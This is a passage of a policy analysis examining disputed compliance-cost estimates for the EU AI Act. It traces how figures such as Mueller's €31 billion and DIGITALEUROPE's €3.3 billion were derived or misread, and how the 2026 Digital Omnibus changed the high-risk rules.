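In their December 2021 paper, Barczentewicz and Mueller replied that the Commission and several academics kept repeating the 10% share "without supporting evidence". They were right, but their main argument concerned the proposal's definition of AI, a list of techniques that they thought covered most software. They gave five examples of simple tools that would count as high-risk.

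Some of the examples fit the high-risk list better than others. A recruitment website that warns applicants when they lack a required licence falls within a listed use, if it counts as AI. Another example was a search tool that helps bank staff answer customers' questions. Barczentewicz and Mueller called it high-risk because it "relates to access to financial services", but the list covered credit scoring, not all banking services.

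They suggested either limiting the law to machine learning whose results people cannot trace or defining AI by what a system can do. Lawmakers did neither, but they dropped the draft's list of techniques. The adopted Act defines AI by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A spreadsheet macro that compares postcodes should therefore fall outside the Act. The new wording removed much of the problem the Center had identified in the draft.

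The next year, Mueller compared the AI Act with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*. The Commission had predicted that the GDPR would save the economy €2.3 billion a year. Mueller cited three Oxford economists who found that it had instead reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8.1% on average. Profits fell by 12.5% at small IT companies and 4.6% at large ones.

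These results are a good reason to suspect that official estimates miss some costs, especially for small companies. They are weaker evidence of how large the AI Act's costs would be, because the GDPR applies to almost any company that handles personal data. Mueller also accused his critics of denying that complex laws raise the cost of doing business, though the Commission and CEPS had both estimated that the Act would cost hundreds of millions of euros a year. He did not return to why he had applied the 17% to all AI.

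### The €31 billion headline of 2026

The €31 billion figure appeared again on 13 March 2026, in the headline of an article by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology and industrial companies, was writing about the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that lawmakers were then negotiating. The figure does not appear in the article's text, which puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year.

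The headline figure is probably Mueller's. Bonefeld-Dahl also wrote that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small company's profits. Both figures match his claims from 2021, and she gave no source for either. She may not have chosen the headline, since magazine editors often write them.

She cited DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) for the €3.3 billion, which the brief presents as the annual cost if 10% of AI products are subject to the Act. The brief cites the support study, but in that study €3.3 billion is the cost to the global AI industry in 2025, under the high forecast and with 10% coverage. The figure for the EU is €726 million. DIGITALEUROPE seems to have used the global number by mistake, which makes the cost about four and a half times too high.

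The mistake is easy to make because Renda and colleagues give only the global range of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in their summary, and the European totals come more than a hundred pages later. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* then repeated the €3.3 billion as the association's estimate of what companies could pay each year.

### What would one company pay?

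DIGITALEUROPE had earlier used the support study more carefully. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023) put the cost for a company of 50 people at around €300,000. That is near the top of the study's range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company without a quality management system.

DIGITALEUROPE and 47 other associations gave higher figures in their *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They wrote that an SME could face €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 in every later year, and attributed both figures to the Commission's own analysis. The €319,000 comes from the support study and already includes the first year's upkeep. Renda and colleagues put upkeep at €71,400 a year, less than half of €150,000.

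The €319,000 figure is also wrong for many of the companies DIGITALEUROPE wanted to help. It was asking for relief for manufacturers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, arguing that other EU laws already regulate them strictly. Experts had told Renda and colleagues that most established medical device companies already have a quality management system. For a 50-person company that already has one, the study's estimate is €159,000 to €202,000.

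The associations added that "further studies" put the initial cost at €600,000. They named one, *European AI Standards* (2025), for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, published the paper with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm.

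It is unclear how DIGITALEUROPE reached €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl lists an annual operating cost of €300,000, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, which add up to that amount. But certification and staff alone come to €300,000, so the operating cost may be the sum of the other two, in which case the €600,000 includes the same costs twice. The joint statement mentions only the staff, the certification and 10–20% of managers' time. The staff cost, at least, recurs every year, so it is odd to call the whole amount initial.

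The claim that such costs would take 30–40% of an SME's profits does not fit €600,000 either. The business Mueller described had a yearly profit of about €1 million, so €600,000 would be about 60% of it. €319,000 and Mueller's €400,000 would be about 32% and 40%, so the percentages may have come from the 2021 debate.

The components are more useful than the total. The table compares them with the support study's figures for a company of 100 employees setting up its first quality management system.

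| Item | Support study, 2021 | German AI Association study, 2025, as cited by DIGITALEUROPE |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff, per year | €62,400 | about €100,000 |
| Outside audits and certification | up to €114,150 | more than €200,000 |
| Managers' time | no separate figure | 10–20% |

If the €100,000 pays for one full-time employee, it works out at about €51 an hour. That supports the experts who told Renda and colleagues that €32 was too low. The certification figure is almost twice the study's maximum. Still, 23 interviews cannot show what a typical company would pay, and the interviewees were describing duties that did not yet apply. Well-funded developers such as Mistral and Helsing are also not typical small businesses.

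In *The AI Act* (2022), the consultancy Intellera made an earlier attempt to estimate the cost for one company. It modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in annual spending on AI research and development. Intellera criticised the official method for treating the compliance cost as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market, and for assuming that every company just breaks even. It worked through four scenarios, the first of which adapted the official method to its model company.

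The average share of AI that is high-risk is a poor guide to what an individual business would pay. If all the AI at Intellera's company were high-risk, it would pay 17.22% of its AI spending, which is about €585,000 a year, or 2.5% of revenue. If the share were 10%, it would pay €59,000. A company that makes only recruitment software has a share of 100%, while one that makes only translation software may have a share of zero. The law could therefore be expensive for specialists in the listed fields even if it costs the European economy as a whole little.

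### How many systems are high-risk?

The best later evidence on the disputed share of high-risk systems comes from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023 it classified 106 business AI systems under the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the other 40%. The true share in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

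Even the lowest figure is above the Commission's range of 5–15%, which supports Mueller's view that the official share was too low. His method gives a five-year cost of €5.6 billion with 18% coverage and €18 billion with 58%, both well below €31 billion. The sample does not represent the whole market, and it counts systems rather than spending on them.

The large number of unclear cases may be the more important result. A company that cannot tell whether its product is high-risk has to pay for legal advice, prepare for the full requirements or risk ignoring them. The 2021 estimates include none of this for systems that turn out not to be high-risk.

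The law has also changed since appliedAI's study. Lawmakers added some uses to the high-risk list, such as pricing life and health insurance. They also let providers exempt a system in a listed area if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers that use the exemption still bear the cost of documenting that decision and registering the system.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the high-risk category again. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that Parliament adopted on 16 June. Lawmakers wrote that the old definition of a "safety component" risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, software that only assists users or improves a machine's performance is not a safety component, even inside a regulated product. Mueller had expected regulators to expand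 the high-risk category over time. Nobody has published a new estimate of the share of systems it covers.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it has been in force since July 2026. It postpones the duties for most listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

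The main reason was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. Without one, it has to work out what "robust" or "accurate" means for its product, often with lawyers' help, and may have to repeat the work once the standard is published. In *AI Act Impact Survey*, Andreas Liebl had warned that start-ups already needed to design their products to comply but had no standards or tools for doing so.

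Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gave a similar explanation. This partly supports those who thought the official estimates were too low, but the preamble gives no figure, and lawmakers attributed the extra burden to delays, whereas the 2021 dispute was about coverage.

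Two weeks before Parliament first voted on its amendments, DIGITALEUROPE and its allies asked for a delay and for the Act's requirements to apply to regulated products only through each sector's existing laws. They got the delay. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, but the Commission can now limit a requirement where a sector's own law gives the same protection.

In its omnibus, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million but did not say whether this was a yearly amount. In 2021 it had put the total cost of the high-risk rules for 2025 at roughly €200 million to €600 million, including outside checks. It is strange that changes the Commission described as technical could save about as much as it had expected the rules to cost.

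Part of the explanation is that the adopted Act contains duties that the 2021 estimates left out. For example, all companies that provide or use AI had to make sure their staff understood it, even if their systems weren't high-risk. The omnibus relaxes this duty. But the figures for documentation also look inconsistent. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* reports that simpler documentation for SMEs and slightly larger companies would save €225 million a year. The support study priced documentation at €4,390 per system, so documenting all 39,000 of the study's high-risk units would cost only €171 million. Either the Commission now thinks documentation costs much more than the study assumed, or the savings include other things.

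The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the omnibus. It argued that the changes would only make agreed rules work more efficiently and that there were no policy options to "meaningfully be tested and compared". Instead, it published a staff document that in many cases relied on the 2021 impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". The Berlin think tank warns that some amendments could create loopholes and legal uncertainty, which could outweigh the savings.

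The Commission's justification is weak, because lawmakers did have options. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards were ready, with a final deadline, while Parliament and the Council of member states chose fixed dates. An assessment could have compared the two approaches and estimated what people lose if protections, such as those against biased hiring software, arrive 16 months later. The savings figure covers only what companies and public authorities no longer have to spend.

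The delay also means that the 2021 forecasts remain untested. Mueller's €31 billion and the support study's totals cover the years up to 2025, before the high-risk duties applied. Companies spent money on preparing, and some gave up projects. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that dropped an AI camera for its safety barriers after looking at the requirements. Cases like this support Mueller's argument about lost innovation, but nobody knows how common they are. The first full year of spending will be 2028 for the listed uses and 2029 for regulated products.
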